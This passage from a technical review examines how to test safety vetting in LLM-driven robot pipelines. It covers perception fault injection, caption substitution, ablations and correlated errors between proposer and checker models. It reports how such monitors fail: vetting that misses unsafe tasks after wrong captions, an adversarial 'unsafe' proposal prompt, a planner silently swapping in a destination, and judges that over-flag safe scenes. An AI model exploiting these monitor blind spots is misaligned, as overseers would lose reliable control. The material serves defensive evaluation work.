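Recognition and mitigation only approximate vetting and proposal. The recognising copy judged a scene, while a vetting stage judges a proposed task. The planner was counted as failing whenever it didn't remove the hazard, but a real proposal stage could harmlessly suggest wiping the counter and leave the cabinet door open. The two copies also worked in parallel, except in a separate test where the planner read a safety judge's answer. The 75% and 95% therefore do not estimate a vetting miss rate. Torres-Fonseca and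 colleagues published agreement on hazardous scenes only for the runs with ground-truth text, so there is no matching table for images alone.

### Descriptions that name the hazard

If a ground-truth description includes a safety judgement, such as "A sharp knife beside the sponge could cut someone" instead of "A knife lies beside the sponge", vetting will look better than it would with any ordinary caption, and the experiment will wrongly attribute failures of judgement to perception. People who write descriptions for a safety study may include such judgements without noticing, so it helps to ask them for a list of objects without showing them the robot's rules.

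The most direct control is to run the experiment with and without the words that express danger. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues did this in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (2026), using scene graphs, which list the objects in a laboratory, their states and their relationships. One version also labelled objects with properties such as "flammable", and the other did not. LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a small open model, had an F1 score of 0.72 with the labels, 0.54 without them and 0 from the image alone. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed hazards and false alarms.) The labels therefore accounted for a quarter of the improvement over the image alone, and the rest came from objects, states and relationships.

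When the same model received the image as well as the labelled graph, its score fell to 0.11. Other models may do better with both inputs, but the drop suggests that adding text to an image isn't equivalent to replacing a caption. A benchmark that adds text could underestimate how much a correct description would help a text-only vetting stage.

A scene description can hint at danger even without danger words. If it mentions only three objects and one is a knife, the selection suggests that the knife matters. Listing every visible object in random order, in the same format for safe and dangerous scenes, removes most of this hint.

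Each dangerous scene should also have a safe twin, such as the same counter with a real spoon in place of the knife. If vetting rejects the task in both, the description has made it stricter but no better at distinguishing dangerous scenes from safe ones. *HazardArena* (2026) used such twins to test a safety judge. With text alone, the judge caught a large share of the unsafe cases but wrongly flagged 25% to 30% of the safe ones, depending on the model. Adding the image cut these false alarms to 14% or 15%.

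False alarms were far more common in SafetyALFRED. Even with the ground-truth text, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a hazard in 87% of moments without one. Its 92.5% recognition rate is still meaningful because the model had to name the right hazard, but a vetting stage that cautious would reject nearly everything.

### Descriptions more complete than the camera view

Simulator records include hidden objects, such as a blade under a napkin or the contents of a closed drawer, that no caption model could report from the robot's image. If the ground-truth descriptions include these objects, the experiment measures the combined effect of better captioning and access to information missing from the image.

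Two versions of the ground truth can separate these effects. One describes only what the robot's camera could show, so the hidden knife becomes "a handle sticking out from under a napkin", and the other describes the whole scene. The improvement from replacing the model's caption with the visible-only version estimates how much a better caption model would help with the same camera. Any further improvement from using the full version estimates how much another viewpoint or moving the napkin would help.

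Lim and colleagues used only visible objects, so the gap between 74.0% and 62.0% is a fair estimate of how much the vision-language model's mistakes reduce performance. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues also restricted the text to visible objects, but their records include each object's mass, material and internal temperature. An ordinary camera doesn't measure mass or temperature, so a visible-only description has to leave out such properties as well as hidden objects. It also needs a rule for partly hidden objects, such as a minimum number of visible pixels, so that a knife showing as three grey pixels doesn't count as visible.

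### Changes in length and style

A simulator's description usually reads like a list, while a caption model writes ordinary sentences. Replacing captions with simulator descriptions therefore changes the input's length and format as well as its accuracy, and length and format can affect results a lot. When Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tried a longer prompt that explained the robot's actions and gave a worked example, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B's recognition rate fell from 60.8% to 44.4% with the same ground-truth text.

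Ground-truth descriptions can make a model do worse. Gemma 3 27B's mitigation rate for open refrigerators fell from 27.8% to 1.6% when it received the correct text. The extra length or the format is a more plausible cause than damaged perception, since the statements about the kitchen were true. Wording can also help without describing the scene any better. When Chang and colleagues reminded their models that the people and animals in the images were living beings, refusals rose from 27.3% to 36.6%.

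The simplest control is to correct only the mistakes in the model's caption, such as changing "spoon" to "knife". Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues similarly used some requests that differ in a single word, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing at the edge of a cliff. Correcting an omission adds words, so the developer can add an equally long statement about a harmless object to a second copy of the caption and compare the two. If the experiment needs the simulator's format, a script or a person can rewrite the model's captions in that format without correcting their mistakes.

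The scenes that the model described correctly provide another check without extra work. Replacing a correct caption with the ground truth shouldn't change much, and in the four-cell example three unsafe tasks get through in those 900 scenes whether the stages read the caption or the ground truth. If that number fell to one after the replacement in a real log, the wording or added detail of the ground-truth descriptions would be affecting the verdicts. Some of the improvement in the 100 misdescribed scenes would then probably have the same cause, and the estimate of 16 passed-on errors would be too high.

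## Injecting perception faults on purpose

Correcting the wrong captions in a log tests only the mistakes that the caption model made, and in the 1,000-scene example those led to just 30 unsafe proposals. In *fault injection*, a developer starts from a correct description, introduces a known error and records what the later stages do. A few hundred scenes can then provide a few hundred misperceptions of any chosen kind, including kinds too rare to appear in a log.

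### One altered fact per run

The developer runs the proposal and vetting stages on a ground-truth description, changes one fact in it, and runs them again. The prompts and model versions stay the same, and so does the random seed if the models allow one. People label the proposals from both runs against the actual scene, which hasn't changed. On the kitchen counter, the faults might look like this:

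| Fault | Correct description | Altered description | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | A knife lies partly under the napkin | No mention of a knife | The robot picks up the napkin and drags the blade along |
| Invented object | A mug and a sponge | A mug, a sponge and a spoon | The robot reaches for a spoon and grips something else |
| Wrong attribute | The mug is full of hot coffee | The mug is empty | The robot tips the mug over |
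| Wrong position | A hand rests beside the mug | A hand rests at the far end of the counter | The arm hits the hand |
| Stale view | Someone is reaching for the mug | Nobody is at the counter, as was true ten seconds ago | The arm hits the person |

Labeling the knife as a spoon removes one object from the scene description and adds one that isn't there. This fault should be a separate category from simple omission, because the false spoon can lead the proposal stage to suggest picking up the knife, and omitting the knife doesn't have that effect.

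Two controls take little extra work. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the developer should run the unaltered description twice to measure this variation. A sham edit, which changes the wording but no facts, shows how much of the effect comes from rewording alone.

### Where to put the fault

A fault in the image, such as a darkened corner or a napkin pasted over the blade, tests the caption model along with everything after it. But the developer can't choose which caption error will result, or be sure that any will. If the vetting model also reads the image, it gets the same altered picture.

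Inserting a fault into the shared caption controls the error directly and imitates one passed on from perception. Inserting it into only one stage's copy of the caption shows which stage the error acts through. In AutoRT's published design, a caption fault could reach vetting only through the wording of the proposed tasks.

Suppose a developer takes 200 correct scene descriptions that each include a knife, changes "knife" to "spoon", and collects one task proposal per description (the numbers are invented).

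| Copies that contain the fault | Unsafe proposals | Vetting caught | Vetting accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Both | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Proposal stage only | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Vetting stage only | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The fault's *unsafe-proposal rate*, the share of altered runs that produce an unsafe proposal, is 30%, compared with 4% without the fault. The *catch rate*, the share of those unsafe proposals that vetting rejects, is 25% when both stages read the wrong caption and 90% when vetting has a correct description. This vetting stage would therefore catch far more unsafe proposals if it had a separate, accurate view of the scene. The vetting-only row is based on eight proposals, too few to estimate a catch rate reliably. A better test of that case would give the vetting stage a few hundred unsafe tasks written in advance.

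These rates estimate two factors of the chain rule, P(U | M) and P(V | U, M), if the injected faults resemble natural ones. They can't be used to estimate P(M), the rate of misperception, because the developer chose how many faults to inject.

### Removing objects from the scene text

The closest published experiment on language-model planners is *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which gave twelve models a household instruction and a text list of the objects in a simulated room, and asked for a formal list of goals. It used four kinds of edit to create 2,574 altered prompts. Three changed the scene text by removing an object that the task needs, replacing object names with synonyms, or swapping in the contents of an unrelated room. The fourth instead added a distractor to the instruction, such as a warning not to bump into a printer in a room without one.

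In VirtualHome, one of the two simulators, individual models still mentioned between 8% and 55% of the removed objects. GPT-4o mentioned 31%. When the room was swapped for an unrelated one, the range was 20% to 71%. Rates were mostly lower in the other simulator, BEHAVIOR, where the instructions specify each movement and leave less for a model to fill in.

Mentioning an object that was removed from the scene list may not be a failure. If a caption model overlooked a washing machine that is really there, a planner that still refers to it is right about the room. Chakraborty and colleagues measured whether the planner follows the instruction or the scene list when the two disagree. AutoRT usually has no user instruction to supply the missing name, so an omitted knife would probably disappear from its proposals, and the danger would come from tasks like "pick napkin" that don't mention it.

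The synonym edit serves as a control because it changes objects' names without changing the facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reverted to the original name for 37% of the renamed objects and mentioned 46% of the removed ones. GPT-4o did so for 27% and 31%, respectively. Much of the apparent response to missing objects may therefore come from copying names from the instruction.

Counting names also measures safety poorly, with errors in both directions. One model responded to the printer warning with the goal of not touching the printer, which counted as a hallucination although it would be harmless. Another was told to turn on a washing machine that was missing from the list, and turned on the shower instead. The hallucination score missed this error because the model named only real objects. A robot developer would need people to label the proposals directly.

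HEAL has no vetting stage, but one of its remedies resembles vetting. When a follow-up prompt named the objects that weren't in the scene, the share of removed objects that Llama 3 8B mentioned fell from 37% to 5%. General advice to stay consistent with the scene lowered it only to 31%. The specific feedback relied on comparing the plan with the scene text, so if that text were wrong, the feedback would push the planner towards the error.

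Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test wrong attributes or positions, and they didn't run the plans on a simulated robot. The models are also old, so the percentages are less useful than the design.

### Obvious faults and plausible ones

Wu and colleagues altered attributes in three high-stakes scenarios for their rule-based verifier. They recorded one plate as both plastic and metallic before a microwave task, and set the chemical composition of a spray bottle to "unknown". They report that the system consistently responded with a question or a refusal. That is the right response, but a checker can recognise a contradiction or a blank without knowing anything about the room. A caption that calls the knife a spoon is complete and consistent, so it would not prompt a question from the verifier.

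*Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment in which GPT-5.4 mini planned 20 missions for a simulated drone and a rover. The drone searched for a victim, and the rover drove to the position the drone reported. Eight missions contained an injected fault. In four of these, a robot was unavailable, and in two, the requested destination lay outside the permitted area. Only the remaining two were perception faults, in which the drone either found the victim but transmitted a corrupted coordinate or finished its sweep without finding anyone.

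In one condition, the planner's prompt contained the rules but nothing enforced them. All eight violating commands were sent, and six moved a robot. The navigation software rejected the other two only because their goals were malformed. Liu and colleagues don't match each fault to its outcome, but a missing or corrupted position is a likely source of a malformed goal, so it may be that no perception fault moved a robot.

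With the same prompt and a conventional program that checked every command just before sending it, none of the eight went out, and the program blocked no valid commands. Eight out of eight is a small sample, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 100%. In a second set of missions, for a humanoid and a four-legged robot with mock interfaces, Liu and colleagues sent identical plans through both conditions. Enforcement cut the invalid steps that went out from 9 of 35 to none, and differences in planning can't explain the change.

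This is good evidence for checking commands outside the language model, but much weaker evidence that such a check protects against misperception. The program rejects a position that is missing or isn't a number, but it would accept a coordinate that is three metres off if it is still inside the permitted area.

A planner can also turn an obvious fault into a plausible one. When asked to carry a cube to a nonexistent "rooftop helipad", the planner with the fullest information silently substituted a real location, "dropoff". The program caught the switch by comparing the plan with the user's request, which a robot that proposes its own tasks doesn't have.

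### Six faults at one intersection

Self-driving researchers have been injecting faults between perception and control for longer, and with much larger samples. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights, where five other vehicles had the right of way. The car's control program received a list of vehicle positions and looked for a gap. In 8,695 runs, the list contained only ordinary sensor error. In the other 9,661, the simulator could add one of six faults.

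| Injected fault | Odds of a collision relative to baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle goes missing | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 |
| A region of the view goes blank | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 |
| All positions rotate by a fixed angle | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 |
| A vehicle appears that isn't there | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 |
| The information arrives late | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 |
| All distances are off by the same proportion | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 |

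Collisions were rare, occurring in about 1.3% of baseline runs and 3.9% of injected runs (own calculation from the published regression estimates). Faults that hide a vehicle were more dangerous than faults that add a nonexistent one, as expected for a control program that waits for a gap.

Small details of a fault mattered as much as its type. Rotating positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, while rotating them to the left had no clear effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds did no detectable harm, but 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Hiding or inventing the first car in the line multiplied the odds by 6, while doing the same with the third car cut the odds to a quarter. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences to the layout of the one intersection they used. An average over injected faults therefore depends heavily on which faults the developer chose,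 and the same would be true in tests of a kitchen robot.

Nascimento and colleagues also report that faults reduced the average closest distance to another vehicle from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. However, something besides the faults must have differed between the baseline and injected runs. In half the injected conditions, a single random draw per run determined whether the fault would occur at all, with probabilities from 1% to 50%, so only about 18% of those runs should have contained a fault. The average distance in that half still fell by 1.73 metres. Each fault would have had to reduce the distance by about 9.5 metres, which is more than the entire 8.62-metre average (own calculations). A possible cause is a side effect of switching the injection module on, which a sham condition with the module on and the fault probability set to zero would have exposed.

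The collision results look sounder. At fault probabilities of 1% and 5%, the odds of a collision were statistically indistinguishable from baseline, and they rose steadily to 8.5 times baseline at 50%. But the odds ratios in the table average over many runs in which no fault occurred, so the ratio of 5.20 for a hidden vehicle probably understates the danger.

### Checking that the fault arrived

*Alpha* (Joy, 2026) used matched pairs to compare a language-model planner, Llama 3, with a scripted one. Each planner attempted 75 episodes of a simulated task in which an arm picks up a block and puts it in a marked zone. Each Llama 3 episode was paired with a scripted episode that had the same random seed, block position and fault. In the 60 pairs where Joy did not corrupt the planner's output text, both planners succeeded in the same 33 and failed in the other 27.

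Joy concludes that the language model has no reasoning deficit under physical, kinematic or perceptual faults, but the experiment could hardly have revealed one. Of the 60 pairs, 40 were in conditions where every episode succeeded or every episode failed. In the other 20, the outcome depended on whether the block slipped from the gripper, and because both planners ran with the same seeds, it slipped for both in the same episodes.

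The perception fault was even weaker. Joy specified delays of about 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds in the block's reported position. But the simulation had run for only half a second when the planner requested the position, so the actual delay was 0.5 seconds at all three settings. In that time the block had dropped 2.5 centimetres onto the table, which was within the gripper's tolerance, and all 15 delayed episodes succeeded for both planners. The scripted planner also read the block's true coordinates directly from the simulator, so the delay may not have affected it at all.

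Llama 3 and the scripted planner differed only when the output text was corrupted. Llama 3 failed all 15 of those episodes because a format check rejected its plans, and the scripted planner passed all 15 because it never wrote its plans as text. The actual corruption rate is uncertain. By Joy's formula, the mildest setting should have corrupted about 46% of plans (own calculation), yet all five episodes at that setting failed. *Alpha* covers one task and one model, with five episodes per setting, so it is most useful as a worked example of the method. Joy discloses the saturated delay and the small samples.

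*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing framework in which the simulator records evidence that each injected fault took effect before a separate set of rules decides whether the robot did anything unsafe. The tests covered 74 combinations of task, robot controller and fault, and 63 yielded valid evidence. Without this check, the other 11 might have counted as cases the robot handled safely.

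The framework also scores safety separately from task success, and 82 valid runs completed the task despite a safety violation. In one, the robot let go of an object before the receiver was ready. A developer can easily check that a caption fault was delivered by searching the logged prompts for the altered sentence and confirming that the correct fact doesn't appear elsewhere, such as in AutoRT's separate list of object names.

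### Why random faults leave out hard scenes

When a developer injects faults into randomly chosen scenes, a misperception is as likely at a bare, well-lit table as at a cluttered sink. Natural captioning and vetting errors may both be more common at the sink, and random injection removes this source of correlation.

At the failure rates in the earlier example, a caption model makes 9 errors in 900 easy scenes and 30 in 100 hard ones. Suppose every error leads to an unsafe proposal, and vetting misses 40% of these proposals in easy scenes and 80% in hard ones. Vetting then misses 71% of the unsafe proposals caused by the model's own errors. If the developer instead injects errors evenly across all 1,000 scenes, 90% of them land in easy scenes, and the measured miss rate is 44%.

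In the formula for the joint failure rate of a caption model and a vetting model, the covariance term Cov(θ_A, θ_B) carries the dependence that comes from hard scenes. If the developer injects a fault with the same probability q everywhere, θ_A equals q in every scene, and a constant has no covariance with anything. Only the passed-on errors remain. For a scene x that always leads to an unsafe proposal, they contribute

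c(x) = q(1 − q) · [m₁(x) − m₀(x)]

where m₁ is the vetting miss rate with the fault and m₀ is the miss rate without it. Random injection is a good way to measure the difference m₁ − m₀, averaged over the scenes tested. It can't show whether the difference is largest in the scenes where real captions go wrong.

Random fault injection is also a problem when the vetting model reads only text. Hard scenes tend to produce particular kinds of error, such as vague names or several omissions at once, and random edits won't reproduce that pattern. For example, a script that draws object names from a dictionary may put a giraffe on the counter, which would be easier to reject than a spoon that isn't there.

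### Replaying real errors

The most direct remedy is to reuse the caption model's real errors in their original scenes. The developer runs the caption model on a large set of scenes, has people label the captions, and stores each wrong caption with its image and a corrected caption. The later stages then run once with each caption. The scene keeps its glare, clutter and unfamiliar objects, so whatever makes it hard for the caption model can also affect vetting. The developer can also use the collection to test a new vetting model without a robot, or to test what happens when only one stage reads the wrong caption.

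Moving an error to another scene separates the two sources of dependence. If the caption model called a half-hidden knife a spoon, the developer can make the same substitution in the description of a scene where a knife is in plain view. In the invented example, vetting would miss 71% of the unsafe proposals when the errors stay in their own scenes and 44% when they move to random ones, and the scenes account for this difference of 27 percentage points.

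Real errors can be much worse for a system than its designers expect from their tests. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that 54 simulated driving scenarios all ended safely when the controller received the simulator's true positions, but only 9 did with a real perception model.

Replay also has limits. A good caption model makes few dangerous mistakes, so a collection of them grows slowly. *EMPERROR* (2024), a study of self-driving planners, points out that a detector's errors are specific to its architecture and trained weights, so a robot with a new caption model needs a new collection.

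### Fitting a model of natural errors

When real errors are too few to replay, a *perception error model* can generate more. It takes the true state of a scene and returns what a particular perception system would probably have reported, mistakes included. Self-driving researchers developed these models because simulating cameras and laser scanners realistically takes a lot of time and computing power.

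*Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (Wong, Zhang et al., 2020) compares simulations of perception at several levels of realism. The simplest gives the planner the true scene, so the planner looks too safe because it never faces a pedestrian the system failed to detect. The next shifts every object by random amounts and deletes objects at the real system's overall miss rate, but it spreads the misses evenly over easy and hard cases. A more detailed version bases the errors on each vehicle's size and movement. The best is a neural network that also receives the road map and the areas hidden from view. It was trained on pairs of true scenes and real perception outputs, and it can add false objects as well as remove real ones.

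Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, give a method that a robot developer could follow more easily. They ran the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on 1,000 recorded street scenes in which people had labelled every object. They matched each labelled object to the nearest detection, then sorted the results by the object's distance and direction from the car and how much of it was visible.

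For each combination, they estimated how likely an object is to go from undetected to detected, or the reverse, from one moment to the next. For an undetected object in condition c,

P(detected next | undetected now, c) = n(undetected → detected) / n(undetected)

where n counts moments in the recordings. If pedestrians who were 20 to 30 metres ahead and mostly hidden went undetected at 100 moments, and the software detected them at the next moment in 30 of those cases, the estimate is 30%. Modelling the changes matters because a pedestrian who goes missing for two seconds is more dangerous than one who flickers in and out of view for the same total time. Two further distributions describe the errors in distance and direction once the software has detected the object. Some combinations had little data, so Piazzoni and colleagues smoothed the estimates by borrowing from neighbouring zones.

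They then ran the fitted errors through a driving simulator, 500 times for each combination of three sensor set-ups and three scenarios. With only a camera, the car came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs. With a laser scanner, alone or combined with other sensors, it never did. The camera set-up placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that the car didn't foresee the collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this problem, because the camera set-up detected the pedestrian about as often as the others.

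For a household robot, the conditions might be the type of object, how much of it is visible, the lighting and the clutter. The model would need a probability for each kind of error, such as omitting a knife, calling it a spoon, or calling it a "utensil". Estimating these probabilities takes more labelled captions than estimating only whether an object is detected, especially for rare objects. Piazzoni and colleagues' model generates errors only for objects that exist, so simulating a caption model that hallucinates objects would require a separate estimate of which ones it adds and where.

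A fitted model restores the link between errors and hard scenes only for the conditions it includes. If glare causes errors in both captioning and vetting but the model ignores glare, the injected errors will be equally common with and without glare, and the dependence caused by glare will disappear again. If the vetting stage normally reads an image, it must also receive the real one, or the scene's difficulty can't affect it.

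Developers can also search a fitted error model for the worst plausible error in each scene, as *EMPERROR* does to push a planner towards unsafe paths. This finds weaknesses in vetting efficiently, but the share of searches that succeed isn't a failure rate, because the search favours errors that a real caption model might make only once in a thousand scenes.

Before relying on generated errors, a developer should compare them with real ones from scenes that weren't used for fitting. Piazzoni and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the vehicle should behave the same way with the fitted errors as with the real perception system. For a robot, meeting this standard means comparing unsafe proposals and vetting misses as well as captions. The driving study with 54 scenarios illustrates how a fitted model can fall short. Its correction method, which used a description of the perception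 model's errors learned from data, made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. In the other 12, the real errors fell outside that description.

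## Removing or replacing one stage at a time

Fault injection shows how the later stages handle an error from perception. Developers usually measure how much a stage adds to the safety of the whole pipeline by *ablation*, which means removing the stage or replacing it with another version and counting the unsafe tasks that then get through. The result depends on which other stages are in place.

In the invented example of 1,000 scenes, the pipeline makes 66 unsafe proposals from the model's captions, and vetting accepts 21. When both stages read ground-truth descriptions, it makes 44 unsafe proposals (8 in the misdescribed scenes and 36 in the rest), and vetting accepts 5.

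| Unsafe tasks that get through | No vetting | With vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Model captions | 66 | 21 |
| Ground-truth descriptions | 44 | 5 |

With captions and no vetting, there are 66 unsafe tasks. Adding vetting alone prevents 45 of them, and correcting the descriptions alone prevents 22. Making both changes prevents 61, fewer than the sum of 67, because either change alone would stop some of the same tasks.

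A *factorial design* runs every combination of stage variants, so a developer can compare the effect of one stage at each setting of the others. If the effect changes, the stages *interact*. The direction of an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it. When the descriptions are correct, vetting prevents fewer unsafe tasks (39 instead of 45) but also misses a smaller share of unsafe proposals (11% instead of 32%). The share is the better scale for judging redundancy, because a vetting stage whose failures were independent of perception would miss the same share with either set of descriptions.

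*Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (Chong, 2026) gives a real example from outside robotics. Chong tested all 16 on-off combinations of four features in a system that answers questions about long documents. One feature, which uses tables of contents to find relevant pages, raised answer quality by 0.30 on a five-point scale when the system didn't check its answers for completeness, and by about 0.06 when it did. Testing the feature only with the check turned off would have overstated its value in the finished system about fivefold. Chong treats this interaction between the feature and the check as suggestive, because it was the only one of eleven interactions whose confidence interval excluded zero, and it shrank when other models scored the answers. An interaction of this size was hard to establish even with 759 scored answers.

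The number of combinations grows quickly, with two sources of scene descriptions, two proposal models and five versions of vetting making 20. The combinations without vetting take little extra work, since every unsafe proposal counts as accepted. Having every vetting variant judge the same stored proposals also helps, since no variant can then look better because it happened to get easier proposals.

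Running only some of the combinations takes less work, but it can lose the information that matters here. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a test of four components that uses 8 of the 16 combinations, chosen so that interactions between two components don't distort the estimate of any single component's effect. In such a half-sized design, each two-way interaction is mixed up with another, so a developer couldn't tell an interaction between captions and vetting from one between the other two components.

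### AutoRT's adversarial test

Ahn and colleagues ran a factorial test of the proposal and vetting stages, combining three proposal prompts with three filtering conditions. They set up five scenes with things the robot should not touch, including sharp items, people and lifelike toy animals. The constitutional prompt contained AutoRT's rules, and the minimal prompt left them out. The unsafe prompt described a robot "tasked with disassembling an office" and gave examples such as "pick pen and poke person". The researchers either left the resulting tasks unfiltered or screened them using a minimal filter without the rules or a constitutional filter with them.

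The table shows the unsafe tasks left after each filter as a share of all tasks proposed, calculated here from the published counts. As in the sample of 259 tasks, a task counted as safe only if it was also feasible, so some "unsafe" tasks may have been infeasible but not dangerous.

| Proposal prompt | No filter | Minimal filter | Constitutional filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 36 of 49 (73%) | 32 of 49 (65%) | 2 of 49 (4%) |
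| Minimal | 41 of 50 (82%) | 29 of 50 (58%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| Constitutional | 15 of 50 (30%) | 13 of 50 (26%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

Suppose a developer started from the full system, with rules in both the proposal prompt and the filter prompt, and removed one set at a time. Removing the filter's rules would raise the share of unsafe tasks from 10% to 26%, while removing the proposal prompt's rules would raise it only to 12%. Adding the two increases to the original 10% predicts 28% with no rules anywhere, but the actual figure is 58%. Removing one set at a time therefore understates the effect of the proposal rules, which lower the unsafe share by 2 percentage points when the filter has its rules and by 32 when it doesn't.

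The constitutional filter missed 2 of the 36 unsafe tasks from the unsafe prompt (6%), 6 of the 41 from the minimal prompt (15%) and 5 of the 15 from the constitutional prompt (33%). The last count corrects an error in the paper, which prints the filter's recall (the share of unsafe tasks it rejected) as 26/39, the same fraction it gives for safe tasks after the minimal filter. The other counts imply 10/15. Both fractions equal two-thirds, so the printed 67% is right.

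The filter therefore missed a larger share of the violations that a careful proposal stage let through. This would be expected when two stages apply the same rules. A proposal stage that follows the rules leaves out the obvious violations, so the violations that remain are tasks where the rules are hard to apply. A filter applying the same rules may well have trouble with those tasks too, much as a second search for software faults tends to miss what the first one missed if it uses the same method. The toy animals may be an example. The rules forbid tasks involving animals, but a worked example in the filter's prompt accepts "grab the teddy bear".

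A developer who measured each stage separately would have underestimated how often unsafe tasks were proposed and accepted. The constitutional prompt produced unsafe tasks 30% of the time, and the filter missed 15% of unsafe tasks from the minimal prompt. Multiplying these rates gives an expected 4.4% of proposals that are unsafe and accepted, less than half the 10% observed. Using the filter's miss rate on the unsafe prompt instead would give 1.7% (own calculations). Deliberately dangerous requests are a poor test set for vetting because many of them are easy to recognise.

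However, the data are too limited to establish the pattern. The difference between 2 of 36 and 5 of 15 would be unlikely to arise by chance if the tasks were independent (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.018), but the tasks came from only five scenes, and a single confusing toy could account for several misses. The difference between 6 of 41 and 5 of 15 matters more for the 4.4% prediction, and it is not statistically significant even assuming independence (p ≈ 0.14). The predicted 4.4% also lies within the 95% confidence interval for 5 of 50, which is about 3% to 22% (all own calculations).

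The minimal filter's prompt still included the worked examples, which cite the rules by number. One example rejects "pick person" because the robot "cannot harm a person". The comparison may therefore understate what the constitution contributes. The test also had no variant with corrected captions, so it can't show how vetting interacts with perception.

### Replacements for the vetting stage

Removing vetting shows how much it prevents, but not why it fails after a wrong caption. A series of replacements that each change only one thing can help explain those failures. The counts below are invented and cover the 66 unsafe proposals in the running example.

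| Version of vetting | Misses after a wrong caption (of 30) | Misses after a right caption (of 36) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 36 | 66 |
| Original model, reads the caption | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Model from another family, reads the caption | 17 | 4 | 21 |
| Original model, reads the image instead | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Original model, reads an image from a second camera | 8 | 5 | 13 |

In this example, switching to another model family barely helps, because the new model reads the same caption, which says "spoon" where there is a knife. Giving the model the image instead removes its dependence on the caption, but it then misses a few hazards that a correct caption would have named. Adding a second camera catches some hazards that the first can't see. The original model must be able to read images, because if the developer switched both the model and the input, they couldn't tell from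 the table which change mattered.

All versions should also receive the same rules and stored proposals. Otherwise, a vetting model with a longer prompt might do better for reasons unrelated to its training or its view of the scene.

### Another model family

It is easy to switch to a vetting model from a different company, and this would help if models from different companies made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

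Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after adjusting for accuracy and other factors. More accurate models also shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Models sold under different brand names may also be the same model. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

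These figures are evidence that models learn the same mistakes, but they don't estimate how often two stages fail together, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong.

In the family comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, which does measure joint failure, a lower correlation between errors barely changed how many false claims both models accepted. The result was similar when they left out the two of five families that had only one model each. Those models appeared only in cross-family pairs and were less accurate than average, which could have hidden a benefit. Without them, joint acceptance fell from 9.8% in same-family pairs to 8.9% in cross-family pairs with one type of probe and didn't change with the other, and among models of similar size there was no statistically detectable reduction. A developer would need labels to check whether a particular pair does better, because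 the consistency floor detects only shared errors that involve self-contradiction.

Using a different model as the checker seems to matter more when a model would otherwise check its own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six vision-language models answer questions about medical images, then had each model judge wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for all six models when the error was their own. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own (own calculation).

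*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 12 language models from four families and found that they tended to accept wrong solutions from their own family as well as from themselves. The more alike two models' outputs were, the more likely one was to accept the other's mistakes, even across families. Similarity between two models is therefore a better guide to whether one will accept the other's mistakes than which companies made them.

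These results support using a different model for vetting than for proposing tasks, but neither experiment closely resembles AutoRT's vetting stage. In both, the checker had the original question, while AutoRT's checker has only the task.

Replacing a model also changes how strict vetting is. *EO-Agents* (Ghazanfari, Tabrizian et al., 2026) tested all eight ways of assigning GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the three stages of a pipeline that filters, writes and judges research ideas. The choice of judge explained about 25% of the variation in importance scores, while the choice of model for each of the other stages explained less than 2%. The same design would suit a robot pipeline with two candidate models for each of captioning, proposing and vetting.

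A stricter vetting model will miss fewer unsafe tasks because it rejects more tasks of every kind, even if it shares all the old model's blind spots. Gorbett and colleagues show how large this effect can be. When two models gave text answers at their default settings, they both accepted 30.2% of false claims. When the researchers adjusted each model to call claims true only as often as its probe did, the figure fell to 13.3%. For a fair comparison, a developer can set both vetting models to reject the same share of safe tasks and then compare their misses after wrong captions.

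### Vetting from the image

The judges in the medical experiment could see the image but were still unreliable. When checking their own answers, the six models accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average. Jin and colleagues then replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset. Of the answers they had accepted before, the models still accepted 66% of the wrong ones and 70% of the right ones. Some of that is reasonable, since a similar image may support the same answer. But using the image did little to help the models tell right answers from wrong ones.

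Even when a model solved the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it still repeated that error, or one compatible with it, in 79% of cases.

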